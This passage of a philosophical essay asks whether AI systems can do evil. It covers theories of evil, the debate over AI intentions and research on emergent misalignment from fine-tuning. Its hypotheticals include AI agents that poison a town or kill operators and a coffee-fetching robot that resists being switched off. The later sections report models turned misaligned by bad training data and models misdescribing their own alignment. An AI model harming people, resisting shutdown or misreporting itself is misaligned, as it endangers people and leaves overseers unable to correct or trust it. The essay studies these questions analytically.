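Calder's test gives a more believable result for marriage, but it would also imply that the practice in NO SINGLE CAUSE isn't evil. Firms could let software set rents and wages without making anyone destitute, so destitution isn't essential to the practice. But the result can depend on how the practice is described. Destitution may well be essential to "automated pricing that continues however many people it ruins", just as abuse may be closer to the essence of a form of marriage that a wife can't legally leave. Calder's test needs a way to choose between such descriptions.

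Card's test has the opposite weakness. Normal road traffic kills a fairly predictable number of people every year, and few people think it is evil. To avoid condemning it, Card would have to rely on her justification clause, weighing the benefits of transport against the deaths and asking whether a safer system is available. People who disagree about those benefits will disagree about whether road traffic is evil, even if they agree on all the facts about the harm.

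### Whether motive returns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Calder wrote, argues that Card's theory requires a motive after all. If evildoers foresee a harm and have no justification for it, they must be inflicting it to get something that doesn't justify it. This is close to Calder's own condition that the wrongdoer act for an unworthy goal. The entry adds that this restriction helps make Card's theory plausible.

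The argument works for deliberate acts. Stalin wanted industrial materials, and they didn't justify a famine. It works less well for negligence, because Card requires only that the harm be *foreseeable*. A power company may fail to inspect a line because a form went to the wrong office, without foreseeing any harm or trying to save money. On Card's theory, the resulting deaths can still be an evil if the mistake was inexcusable. So her theory does without motive, but only in the cases where people are most reluctant to use the word "evil".

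### Failed attempts and small cruelties

Card's focus on harm is also open to objections from cases where little or no harm occurs. Matthew Kramer, Luke Russell and Paul Formosa all think that an attempt to bomb a room full of innocent people can be evil even if the police stop it. An AI system that tried to poison a town by opening a valve, and failed only because the valve was rusted shut, would be a similar case.

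The 2002 definition may help here, since it includes harms that seriously risk people's basic needs. But it still requires a harm, and a bomb that the police quietly remove may harm nobody. The shorter 2010 wording doesn't mention risk. Calder says that in such cases the attempt reveals an evil character but isn't itself an evil act. Card can't easily give the same answer, because her theory doesn't assess characters.

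Other examples involve small cruelties. Garrard has suggested that schoolyard bullies do evil although they cause fairly little harm. Stephen de Wijze argues that it would be evil to torture and kill a lifelike robot, even if the torturer knew it wasn't conscious. Some philosophers also think it is evil merely to enjoy watching another person's agony. Card's defenders can reply that bullying often does serious harm, which seems right. They can also deny that torturing the robot is evil, since no one's life could become intolerable as a result. The voyeur's case is harder to dismiss, because the suffering is real even though he doesn't add to it.

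### A difference in kind or in degree

In *A Conception of Evil*, Formosa calls evil a "wrong-intensifier". This could mean that an evil act is simply wrong beyond some threshold, or that it has a property ordinary wrongs lack. Russell takes the first view, that evil is only extreme wrongdoing. Garrard and McNaughton take the second and hold that evil is distinct from wrongness, "however extreme". Card's theory may seem to support Russell, because ordinary wrongs can also be foreseeable, inexcusable and harmful, and evils usually differ from them in how bad the harm is.

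The dispute is partly about what counts as a difference in kind between evil and ordinary wrongdoing. Steiner, Garrard and Russell use a strict test, on which every evil act must have some property that no ordinary wrong has. For Steiner, this property is the wrongdoer's pleasure. Calder thinks this test is too strict and asks only whether the two concepts have different essential properties. Card's theory passes Calder's test because an evil must involve intolerable harm, while a wrong such as cheating may have no victim.

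Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington proposed a third possibility in 2016, which they illustrate with altruism and heroism. Both involve acting for the sake of others at some sacrifice or risk to oneself. But an act is more altruistic the more it is done for others, and more heroic the greater the sacrifice or risk. Two concepts can therefore have the same elements but differ in which element determines the degree. Applying this to Card's definition, they argue that the amount of harm determines how evil something is, but not how wrong it is.

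For example, two power companies skip the same inspection for the same reason. One company's resulting blackout kills three patients, and the other's kills three hundred. On this reading of Card, the second is a far greater evil, although the companies may have acted equally wrongly. Calder has published a rebuttal, and Russell could object that the number of deaths affects how wrong an act is.

Their answer matters most when an ordinary fault leads to an enormous harm. A developer might fail to run one safety test, and the untested system might then kill millions. If Liberto and Harrington are right, that failure could be both a fairly common kind of wrong and one of the greatest evils in history. If Russell is right, the failure was evil only if it was extremely wrong, and it is hard to say that of a skipped test unless the deaths make it so.

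## Evil with no one responsible, and the case against using the word

Under Card's theory, the hospital deaths in MISTAKE are a terrible accident if everyone involved has a good excuse. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, would still call the deaths evil, because they hold that an act can be evil even when no human or machine is to blame for it.

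### Acts first, agents second

Floridi and Sanders borrow their vocabulary from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of self-contained objects that send each other messages. An agent is whatever starts a process, and a patient is whatever the process affects. They call an act evil, regardless of what the agent wanted, if it damages or could damage the patient's welfare "severely and unnecessarily". They call an agent evil only in a secondary sense, when most of its acts or intentions are evil, and they admit that "most" is hard to define for an open-ended series of acts.

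Because the definition includes acts that could do damage, it covers the AI system that tried to poison a town but failed because the valve was rusted shut, a case that was difficult for Card's account. The definition still requires a possible victim and a source of the damage. But when many agents interact, the source may be too vague or complex to identify, as in NO SINGLE CAUSE.

They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they want data and programs to count as possible victims too. To judge acts in cyberspace, they rank its possible states from better to worse and call the ranking an entropy structure. The ranking depends on human judgment, since deleting data can be vandalism or useful tidying. Once people have settled the ranking, they can prove whether an act is evil. Let s be the state before the act and s′ the state after it.

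- The act is good if s′ never ranks worse than s, whatever state the act starts from.
- The act is evil if s′ ranks worse than s in at least one possible case.

This formal test leaves out severity. By this standard, a program that would lose one useful file in one rare situation does evil. That is hard to take seriously if "evil" is our strongest condemnation. The verbal definition is more plausible.

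### A third kind of evil

Floridi and Sanders think some modern harms do not fit well into the traditional division between natural and moral evil. One of their examples is a monitor that restarts during surgery because its software conflicts with another program. They sort agents by whether the agents depend on people for their existence and whether they are autonomous. An autonomous agent senses its surroundings and responds to them in pursuit of its own goals, without another agent directly intervening.

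| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A person, an animal, a god | A robot, an expert system, a software virus |
| Not autonomous | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from natural, autonomous agents who are responsible for what they do, and natural evil comes from all other natural agents. Any evil that an artificial agent does is *artificial evil*.

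Technology also turns some natural evils into moral ones. Floridi and Sanders write that a death from smallpox now would be a moral evil, because people know how to prevent the disease. They say the same of most of the ten plagues of Egypt. Technology therefore makes people responsible for more of the world's misfortunes, though it also creates a kind of evil that is perhaps nobody's fault.

### Kekes on evil that nobody chose

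In *Facing evil*, Kekes (1990) traced most evil to habitual, unchosen actions that come from defects of character. In a 1998 article, which Floridi and Sanders discuss, he set out four conditions for an autonomous action: the agent chooses it, nothing forces the choice, the agent understands its significance, and the agent has judged it favourably against the alternatives. A great deal of evil fails at least one of these conditions. For example, a man who beats his children as his father beat him, and has never thought of doing anything else, has not judged his action against alternatives, but Kekes would still hold him responsible.

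Many philosophers would object that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. The disagreement comes down to four claims that can't all be true:

1. An act is evil if it causes serious and morally unjustified harm.
2. Whoever does an evil act is responsible for it.
3. Some agents who cause such harm were unable to choose otherwise.
4. Nobody is responsible for failing to do what they were unable to do.

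Kekes gives up the fourth claim, while Floridi and Sanders keep it and give up the second. They argue that his four conditions describe freedom, whereas autonomy means only that an agent regulates itself, which a machine can do without understanding anything. They conclude that an animal or a program that regularly causes evil can be evil in the secondary sense, without intent or responsibility, though they add that this wouldn't justify abusing it.

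One can also give up the first claim, as Card and Calder do when they require somebody to be culpable. This is the natural choice for anyone who thinks that calling an act evil condemns whoever is behind it.

Kekes's answer would be the harshest for machines. If responsibility doesn't depend on choice, the fact that a model never chose its training doesn't excuse its conduct. But in 2005 he required malevolence for evil, so a system with no ill will wouldn't count as evil.

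### Parents, owners and coins

An obvious objection is that artificial evil is just human wrongdoing under a new name, since people made the machines. Floridi and Sanders first reply that even people who believe God made nature speak of "natural" evils rather than "divine" ones. They concede that this reply is weak, because the name we give an evil doesn't determine who is responsible for it.

Floridi and Sanders's better reply separates two kinds of artificial agent. Pollution and traffic are extensions of what people do, like tools, so the evil they cause really is human wrongdoing. An autonomous program is different because it may act on what it has learned, or on a random number. They compare its makers to parents. We may partly blame parents for what a child does, but normally "the sins of the sons will not be passed on to the fathers". They say that the programmers of Deep Blue, the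 computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were only indirectly responsible for its win and couldn't explain in chess terms how it played.

Floridi and Sanders's comparison of artificial agents to children works best for grown-up children. We stop blaming parents for a son's crimes because he is now responsible for them himself, and Floridi and Sanders deny that artificial agents can be responsible. They also compare these agents to pets, which can cause "all imaginable evils" without being responsible for any. But when a dog mauls a child, people ask who let it off the lead. They have more reason to look at the owner because the dog can't be held responsible.

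Unpredictability is a poor excuse too. Floridi and Sanders say that someone who gives away a coin is hardly responsible for decisions that others make by tossing it. That is true of an ordinary coin. But suppose an engineer connects a coin-tossing machine to a gas valve in an occupied building. He can't predict how the coin will land, but he is responsible for any deaths because he decided what the coin would control.

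A disaster can still have no culprit, for instance if the fault in MISTAKE was undetectable. But the people involved would be blameless because they took proper care, not because the machine was autonomous.

It is also unclear how the scheme applies to NO SINGLE CAUSE. The scheme lists inflation among the agents that aren't autonomous and whose evil amounts to human wrongdoing. But each of the systems that set the prices and rents is autonomous.

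### Whether this is evil in the narrow sense

On this theory, an AI system can do evil without malice or intent, but so can an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders count natural disasters among evil actions, and an earthquake that destroys a city does severe damage that serves no purpose. They introduce evil as "the most comprehensive expression of ethical disapproval", but nobody disapproves ethically of an earthquake. Their concept is narrower than the broad sense, because it requires severity and so excludes toothaches and harmless lies. It still lacks the condemnation that defines the narrow sense, so their conclusion that an AI system can do evil is compatible with the view that a machine can't be evil because nobody can condemn it.

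They could answer with Oedipus, whom they mention as an example of tragedy. He killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Most people who see the play, even if they think he had an excuse, feel something stronger than the pity they would feel if a falling rock had killed his father. Perhaps an act can be horrifying whether or not anyone is to blame for it. But much of the horror comes from watching Oedipus find out what he has done and recognise it as his own act. Nothing in MISTAKE suggests that the grid system could do the same.

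*A new problem of evil?* (Aslantatar, 2025), a three-page article in *Religious Studies*, places artificial evil between the two traditional kinds. The harm comes from human design, as in moral evil, but may arise without anyone intending it, as in natural evil. Aslantatar argues that artificial evil is still evil because the suffering is real, just as artificial intelligence is still intelligence although it isn't biological. But the suffering after an earthquake is just as real, so this shows only that the harm is an evil in the broad sense.

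Aslantatar also draws a parallel with the Free Will Defence, the argument that God may permit moral evil because it is good for there to be free creatures, and asks whether the autonomy of AI systems might likewise be worth its harms. The Free Will Defence relies on freedom being valuable in the creatures that have it. Companies mostly give AI systems autonomy because it is useful to somebody else, so the question is an ordinary one of weighing benefits against harms. Floridi and Sanders had already denied that makers of machines face a version of God's problem. Human makers are fallible, have incomplete knowledge and may be malevolent, so there is no perfect goodness to reconcile with the harm.

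### Can an animal be evil?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about animals. Floridi and Sanders cite a 1995 exchange in the journal *Between the Species*, in which Rosenfeld used Kekes's theory to ask whether animals can be evil and Dixon responded. The question is awkward for Kekes because, if people can be responsible for habits they never chose, he needs some other reason not to blame a dog that habitually attacks children.

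Hunt (2021), in *Noble Animals, Brutish Animals*, calls an animal's disposition "brutish" if it would be a moral vice in a moral agent, and holds that brutishness is bad. The same reasoning applies to machines. A readiness to poison towns for the sake of chemical output would be callous in a person, so it is a bad trait in the agent in SIDE EFFECT, whether or not anyone can blame the agent. Hunt's term lets us criticise the machine as well as its maker, without the condemnation that "evil" carries.

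Some philosophers think that animals may be moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* observes that the debate depends as much on concepts as on facts about particular species. For example, *Morality and Rationality*, an article in *Zygon*, finds that whether our approval of a mouse's good deed is moral approval depends on how we define morality. Mark Rowlands proposes a middle category of "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons without being responsible for what they do. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, rejects the view that a creature must pass some threshold to be a moral agent.

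If moral agency has no threshold, a creature or machine might have only a little of it, and it is unclear how responsible such an agent would be for enormous harm. Wilby (2023) addresses this in *Sinful AI* using P. F. Strawson's idea that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as blame and resentment. We may excuse a sociopath for a tactless remark, because noticing other people's feelings takes more sympathy than he has, but we don't excuse him for torture, because seeing that torture is wrong takes hardly any. Wilby argues that an AI system with strong reasoning and weak empathy could likewise be responsible for atrocities, though not for smaller wrongs.

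He therefore expects half-integrated systems to be more capable of evil than fully autonomous ones, which would take part in our moral practices as people do. Floridi and Sanders also saw danger in a mismatch between a program's great autonomy and its limited intelligence, but concluded that such a program couldn't be responsible.

Wilby's argument requires the system to have some empathy. If it can't respond to people's moral attitudes at all, he treats it as a tool that we have to manage. This reverses Garrard's result, that an agent which gave human welfare a tiny weight did no evil because it hadn't silenced anything. Wilby thinks even a faint capacity to care makes blame possible. He seems closer to the truth about people, since we do blame those who could have cared enough and didn't. Whether any machine has even that faint capacity is a separate question.

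### The case against the word

Some philosophers and historians want to stop using "evil" but keep words such as "right" and "wrong". The word has been falling out of use in many European languages since the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors, scientists and moral philosophers came to prefer more manageable ideas such as harm, pain and misfortune. Łukomska notes that Western philosophers had little interest in "evil" until the atrocities of the Second World War revived it.

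Friedrich Nietzsche, the best-known sceptic, argued in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) that powerless people invented the concept of evil out of envy, hatred and resentment, to take revenge on their oppressors. He thought it also taught people to value relief from suffering above creative achievement. Later sceptics have mostly taken up his suspicion of the people who use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their three main complaints.

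One argument against using the word "evil" is that it implies the supernatural. Vampires, witches and demons are standard examples of evil beings. If the concept necessarily refers to dark forces, and there are none, the word should be used only in fiction.

**The word "evil" explains nothing.** The historian Inga Clendinnen thinks that calling an act evil dismisses it as incomprehensible. Phillip Cole discusses the two ten-year-old boys in England who tortured and murdered two-year-old James Bulger. Other boys with similar backgrounds don't commit such crimes. People call the killers evil to account for the difference, but the word doesn't explain why these two boys killed and the others didn't.

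**Calling people evil makes cruelty toward them easier to justify.** When President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil", he probably made peaceful relations with them less likely. By calling terrorists "evildoers", he probably also made it more likely that suspects would be mistreated.

Cole began his research intending to show, against Hobbes, Hume and Kant, that human beings can will suffering purely for its own sake. After studying child murderers, torturers and the perpetrators of the Holocaust, he could no longer make sense of the idea. He now thinks evil belongs to mythology. Calling someone evil makes him a character in a story, with only the motives the plot requires, so nobody needs to find out his real ones.

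Cole sees the same danger in academic philosophy. Luke Russell describes an evil person as someone who is strongly disposed to do evil when free to do as he wants, and who can't easily be changed by moral argument. Russell concludes that such people are "write offs" for practical purposes, and accepts that judging an enemy evil in this sense demonises him. Matthew Kramer argues that a community has a duty to execute the very worst offenders, because keeping them alive taints it. Cole would rather study the conditions that lead people to commit atrocities. He points out that the journalist Adam Hochschild, reporting on appalling crimes in the Congo, wrote about greed, fear and demagogues without using the word "evil".

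### How the defenders reply

The charge about the supernatural is the easiest to answer. Card and Garrard reply that there is a secular concept of evil, and none of the modern theories described so far refers to demons.

Garrard and Russell say that "evil" explains things no worse than "good" or "wrong", which nobody proposes to abolish. The word may be worth keeping just to describe things. Garrard adds that if evil acts come from a distinctive kind of motivation, calling an act evil partly explains it, and also explains why it horrifies us. Cole objects that the label adds nothing to Garrard's explanation. That seems right, but the label can have another use. A murder verdict doesn't explain why the killer did it, but it still matters.

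The dispute about cruelty is harder to settle. Card argues that if the risk of abuse were a good enough reason to drop a concept, we would have to drop "right" and "wrong" too. A sceptic can reply that "evil" is more dangerous than either, because the condemnation is harsher and listeners can't tell whether the speaker means that someone is malevolent or beyond reform. In *The Atrocity Paradigm*, Card regrets that Nietzsche's influence has led people to ask about the "hidden agendas" of those who speak of evil rather than about evildoing itself. She also suspects that some sceptics find preventing evil overwhelming and prefer the easier task of questioning other people's motives. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

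Card argues more convincingly that the concept helps us decide what to deal with first. She thinks, for instance, that preventing domestic violence is more urgent than securing equal pay. Goldberg, in a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, similarly argues that "wrongdoing" is too coarse a word to cover both a bank robbery and a genocide, and that misuse of "evil" shows only that we should use it carefully. Goldberg's definition requires human agency to cause the harm, so harm for which only a machine was responsible would not count as evil.

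### Calling a machine evil

Some of these complaints have more force when the supposed evildoer is a machine. Cole describes a popular image of evil in which monsters, some from outer space, want to destroy us for no further reason. This image gets a murderer's motives wrong, and it may attribute motives to an AI system that has none. Even Wilby, who uses the word with care, introduces the AI people fear as an "artificial Satan or Mephistopheles". In the same paragraph he gives Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything in the world into paperclips, though such an AI needn't hate anyone.

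Calling an AI system evil could also draw attention away from the people who made it. Cole objects that once we call someone evil, we stop asking about his history. An AI system's history consists largely of people's decisions, such as what to train it on, how to test it and what to let it control. Treating the system as a monster might therefore let a guilty person go free, which seldom happens when we treat a murderer as one. Floridi and Sanders's theory adds to this risk, because under it the makers of autonomous agents may not be morally accountable for what those agents do.

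The word "evil" is also of little use to an engineer investigating a disaster, because it doesn't identify what to change. The engineer could learn that from a report that the agent in SIDE EFFECT disregards any effect its target leaves out.

The complaint about cruelty, however, is much weaker for AI systems. Nobody is imprisoned or executed because people call a program evil, and the closest equivalent to Kramer's execution would be deleting the program. Russell's reason for writing people off may not apply either, since developers can retrain a model that doesn't respond to moral argument. But some AI systems might turn out to have interests, in which case mistreating them could be wrong. Hatred of a machine could also spread to its engineers or to the country that built it, much as the phrase "axis of evil" cast suspicion on whole populations.

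Most of these dangers come from applying the word to the system rather than to what happened. Calling the AI evil suggests that it meant harm and that there is no need to look further for a culprit. Calling the poisoning in SIDE EFFECT an evil makes no claim about the agent's mind and leaves open the question of who should have prevented it.

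## Do AI systems have motives or intentions?

The six test cases specify what each system knows and wants. With a real system, someone would have to find this out, and the answer determines whether several accounts of evil apply to it. Calder's account applies only to an agent with desires, and Kekes's only to one with ill will. If AI systems have neither, nothing they do is evil on those accounts, even if it kills many people.

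The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what an intention is. Some philosophers think that only a mind that understands what it is doing can intend anything. Others think a system has intentions if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had goals.

### What an intention requires

The stricter view often starts from "intentionality", a technical term for being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. The term has little to do with acting on purpose. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which takes its definitions largely from the philosopher John Searle, treats intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object that means something to that subject. A map of Paris is also about Paris, but only because people read it that way, and nothing means anything to the map. If a language model is like the map, it has no purposes of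 its own, good or bad.

Grindrod argues that a language model's words are about things on their own. He relies on Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word is about something if it does its job by means of a mapping onto the world, and claims that language models produce words by exploiting such a mapping. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that even if he is right, this doesn't show that the model does the mapping intentionally, so it doesn't justify crediting the model with mental states. The article finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

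On the strict view, an agent can have intentions that it can't report. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that words have meaning only when the speaker has the right intentions. It allows that a speaker may be unable to put such an intention into words, and excludes only processes that are completely inaccessible to consciousness, such as digestion. So neither a person's silence about her aims nor a model's fluent account of its own would be enough to show whether the speaker meets this standard.

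The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a much lower standard. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win and working out what it would then do, rather than by tracing its circuits. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and thought there was nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the intentional stance misleads people about language models. It claims that digital electronics is a complete account of what happens inside the computer, so there are no beliefs or feelings there. This argument is too broad, because electrical and chemical signals may be a complete account of what happens inside a skull, and people still have beliefs. The article argues more convincingly that people instinctively attribute mental states to anything that can talk to them.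 A model that talks about its hopes will therefore seem to have hopes, even if assuming it has them doesn't help predict its behaviour.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a position in between. It denies that the models have consciousness, human-like understanding, or unified beliefs and intentions, but accepts words like "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, meaning the part a state plays in producing behaviour. A woman's intention to catch an early train is unified in the sense that it affects when she packs, what she tells her friends and how she sets her alarm. A model, by contrast, might pursue an aim in one conversation and show no trace of it in the next.

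A functional definition could cover most of the mental states in the test cases, but only part of malice. A system could want harm for its own sake in the functional sense if it kept causing suffering that served none of its other goals. But hatred and pleasure seem to require feelings, so a system without consciousness could not have them. Intention is easier to define functionally, and computer scientists have defined it mathematically.

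### A formal test

Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. This example comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The earlier paper defined intention in terms of what an agent would do if its act made no difference to the outcome.

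Let U(a) be how well the agent expects to do, by its own standards, if it performs act a. Let U(b | o) be how well it expects to do if it performs some other act b, but outcome o is guaranteed to happen just as it would have under a. To a first approximation, the agent intends o if there is an alternative b for which

U(a) ≤ U(b | o).

In other words, once o is certain, the agent has no reason left to prefer a.

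Two of the test cases can be worked through with invented numbers. In SIDE EFFECT, suppose the agent values only output. Its plan produces 100 units and poisons the town's water, while a slower plan produces 95 and leaves the water clean. If another factory upstream were about to poison the water anyway, the slower plan would still produce only 95 units, so the agent would stick to its own plan. In MEANS, suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of killing the operators subtracts 1. If a gas leak were about to kill them anyway, the agent could do nothing and get the full 10.

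| Case | Outcome guaranteed | Value of what the agent does | Value of the alternative, given the guarantee | Does the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDE EFFECT | The water is poisoned | 100 | 95 | No |
| SIDE EFFECT | The plant produces 100 units | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| MEANS | The operators die | 9 | 10 | Yes |

Ward and colleagues give similar examples. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money. He knows the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it. A robot fetching coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off, and it intends to stop them because staying on is a step in its plan.

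The law is often stricter about side effects. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton says such a definition should allow for indirect intent. By this broader standard, someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money intends the passengers' deaths, because they are almost certain to follow. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) is an attempt to add this to the formal test. The agent in SIDE EFFECT intends the poisoning by the broader standard, and adopting that standard would reverse the verdict under Calder's 2013 wording, which requires the evildoer to intend significant harm.

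The test doesn't distinguish MEANS from MALICE, since both agents intend the harm. The agent in MEANS would leave the operators alone if its task were certain to be finished anyway, but no such guarantee would stop the model in MALICE, because it has no goal beyond the suffering. Asking whether a guarantee would prevent the harm comes close to a test of motive, at least in the functional sense.

### Where the test goes wrong

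An agent can have several reasons for one act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants to kill them both. If Rufus were sure to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The simple test, which considers one outcome at a time, would imply that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would, if guaranteed together, remove his reason to act. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

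The result also depends on which alternatives we compare. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save George, or do nothing. He saves George. Comparing this with doing nothing shows only that he intended to save George, but comparing it with saving Tom and Jim shows that he also intended to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest including what society regards as the moral option among the alternatives. Determining what an agent intended then involves a moral judgment as well as facts about the agent's mind.

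A harder problem is deciding how to divide up the events. Suppose a trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. The person who diverts it intends the man's death if we treat the collision and the death as one event, but intends only the collision, and not the death, if we treat them as separate events. This is the problem of closeness again. MEANS avoids it by stipulation, but nobody can specify in advance how a real system represents what it is doing.

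Ward and colleagues also offer a test for intention that doesn't require access to the system's beliefs. An experimenter changes the situation so that some outcome is guaranteed and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply this test to an earlier experiment, in which a program had learned to play a video game with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran on to the end, so it had never been trying to get the coin. Another version of the program, trained with coins in many places, did go for the coin.

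They ran the same test on GPT-4. When asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it kept dropping hints until the user said the word, but didn't stop if the user said "apple".

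The test worked less well in another trial, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user already knew how to make C-4. This is always a risk with a language model, since the usual way to guarantee an outcome is to write it into the prompt.

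The test is also easy to pass. Even a thermostat passes, because it stops heating a room that something else is keeping warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. Someone who holds the strict view will reply that adapting to circumstances, however extensively, does not amount to understanding. The test can't resolve that dispute, but it can help establish whether a system was working towards a harm or merely letting it happen.

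### Emergent misalignment

The most discussed evidence that an AI system can acquire something like a bad motive comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

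Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared in models trained on this version. Since the code was nearly the same in both cases, the models must have been sensitive to the apparent purpose of whoever was supplying it.

A model can respond to signs of someone's purpose without sharing it, so the models had not necessarily learned malice. Insecure code is also weak evidence of malice in particular, since a programmer who hands it to an unsuspecting customer may want to hurt them or may just not care.

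*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations for why training a model on bad examples of a narrow task changes its behaviour more broadly. The first, which is the only one to involve anything like a character, is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what sort of author it is supposed to be, and applies this in all contexts. The second is that some of the internal adjustments that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

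Nadaf looked for such a character in a standard 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any bad training. The model processed the same text twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences overlapped 657 times more than chance would predict. Nadaf calls the shared pattern a persona subspace.

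Fine-tuning on bad data normally produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf blocked the subspace throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Blocking a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the misbehaviour in that model. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is specifically about bad character, because blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found also did not reappear in the model's answers. The versions that Nadaf trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational framing 4.5% to 8.0%. A difference in the expected direction appeared only in how the first training step pushed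 the model.

The pattern also comes from a contrast between recklessness and caution. Recklessness is a much less culpable mental state than malice. Even if fine-tuning activates a character that was already there, Nadaf's method identifies that character as someone who takes dangerous risks, and such a person doesn't necessarily want anyone to suffer.

### Whether there is one evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the models take on a general evil persona. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then asked the models 822 questions that could plausibly draw a harmful answer. They measured how far each question's representation in the original model was from the average of the training examples. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the "evilness" of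 the answers from 0 to 100.

The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was −0.73, where −1 means the rankings are exactly opposite. In the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training.

Li and colleagues also compared four fine-tuned models with the same models told to act evil. On a broader set of questions, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 for models told to be evil, and +0.43 for models shown eight examples of evil answers. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs from a change of persona. But in one of the four models, Olmo-3.1-32B, the instruction to be evil produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning did.

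The result counts against a character that is equally evil everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a motive with a narrower scope, because human malice is selective too. A man who hates his neighbours after a quarrel over a fence may be pleasant at work, and an observer could predict his cruelty quite well from how closely a situation resembled that quarrel. The scoring also doesn't measure motive. GPT-5.4 was told to rate how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" each response was, so dangerous advice would score highly whether it came from hatred, indifference or a mistake.

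Li and colleagues seem to disagree with Nadaf about whether one internal pattern is responsible. In one of their models, trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with that training cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing from the same model a direction found in another model, trained on insecure code, raised the rate to 15.3%. But Nadaf looked for a pattern in a model before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues compared models after it, and a shared starting point could still lead to different results.

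If fine-tuning gave a model a single evil character, we might expect the model to describe itself that way. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by training versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data. They gave each version a description of an aligned AI system and a description of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled. They also asked each version 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions drew at least one harmful answer.

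| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the "misaligned AI" description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions that called themselves aligned also usually failed to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

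This looks like the self-deception that Calder saw in people who seem banal, but Weckauff and colleagues have a simpler explanation. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the model represents harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, so training can change one and barely affect the other. The models that report being misaligned may be no more self-aware, because a model playing a villain would call itself a villain without any introspection. So a model's reports about its character are not good evidence of its motives in either group.

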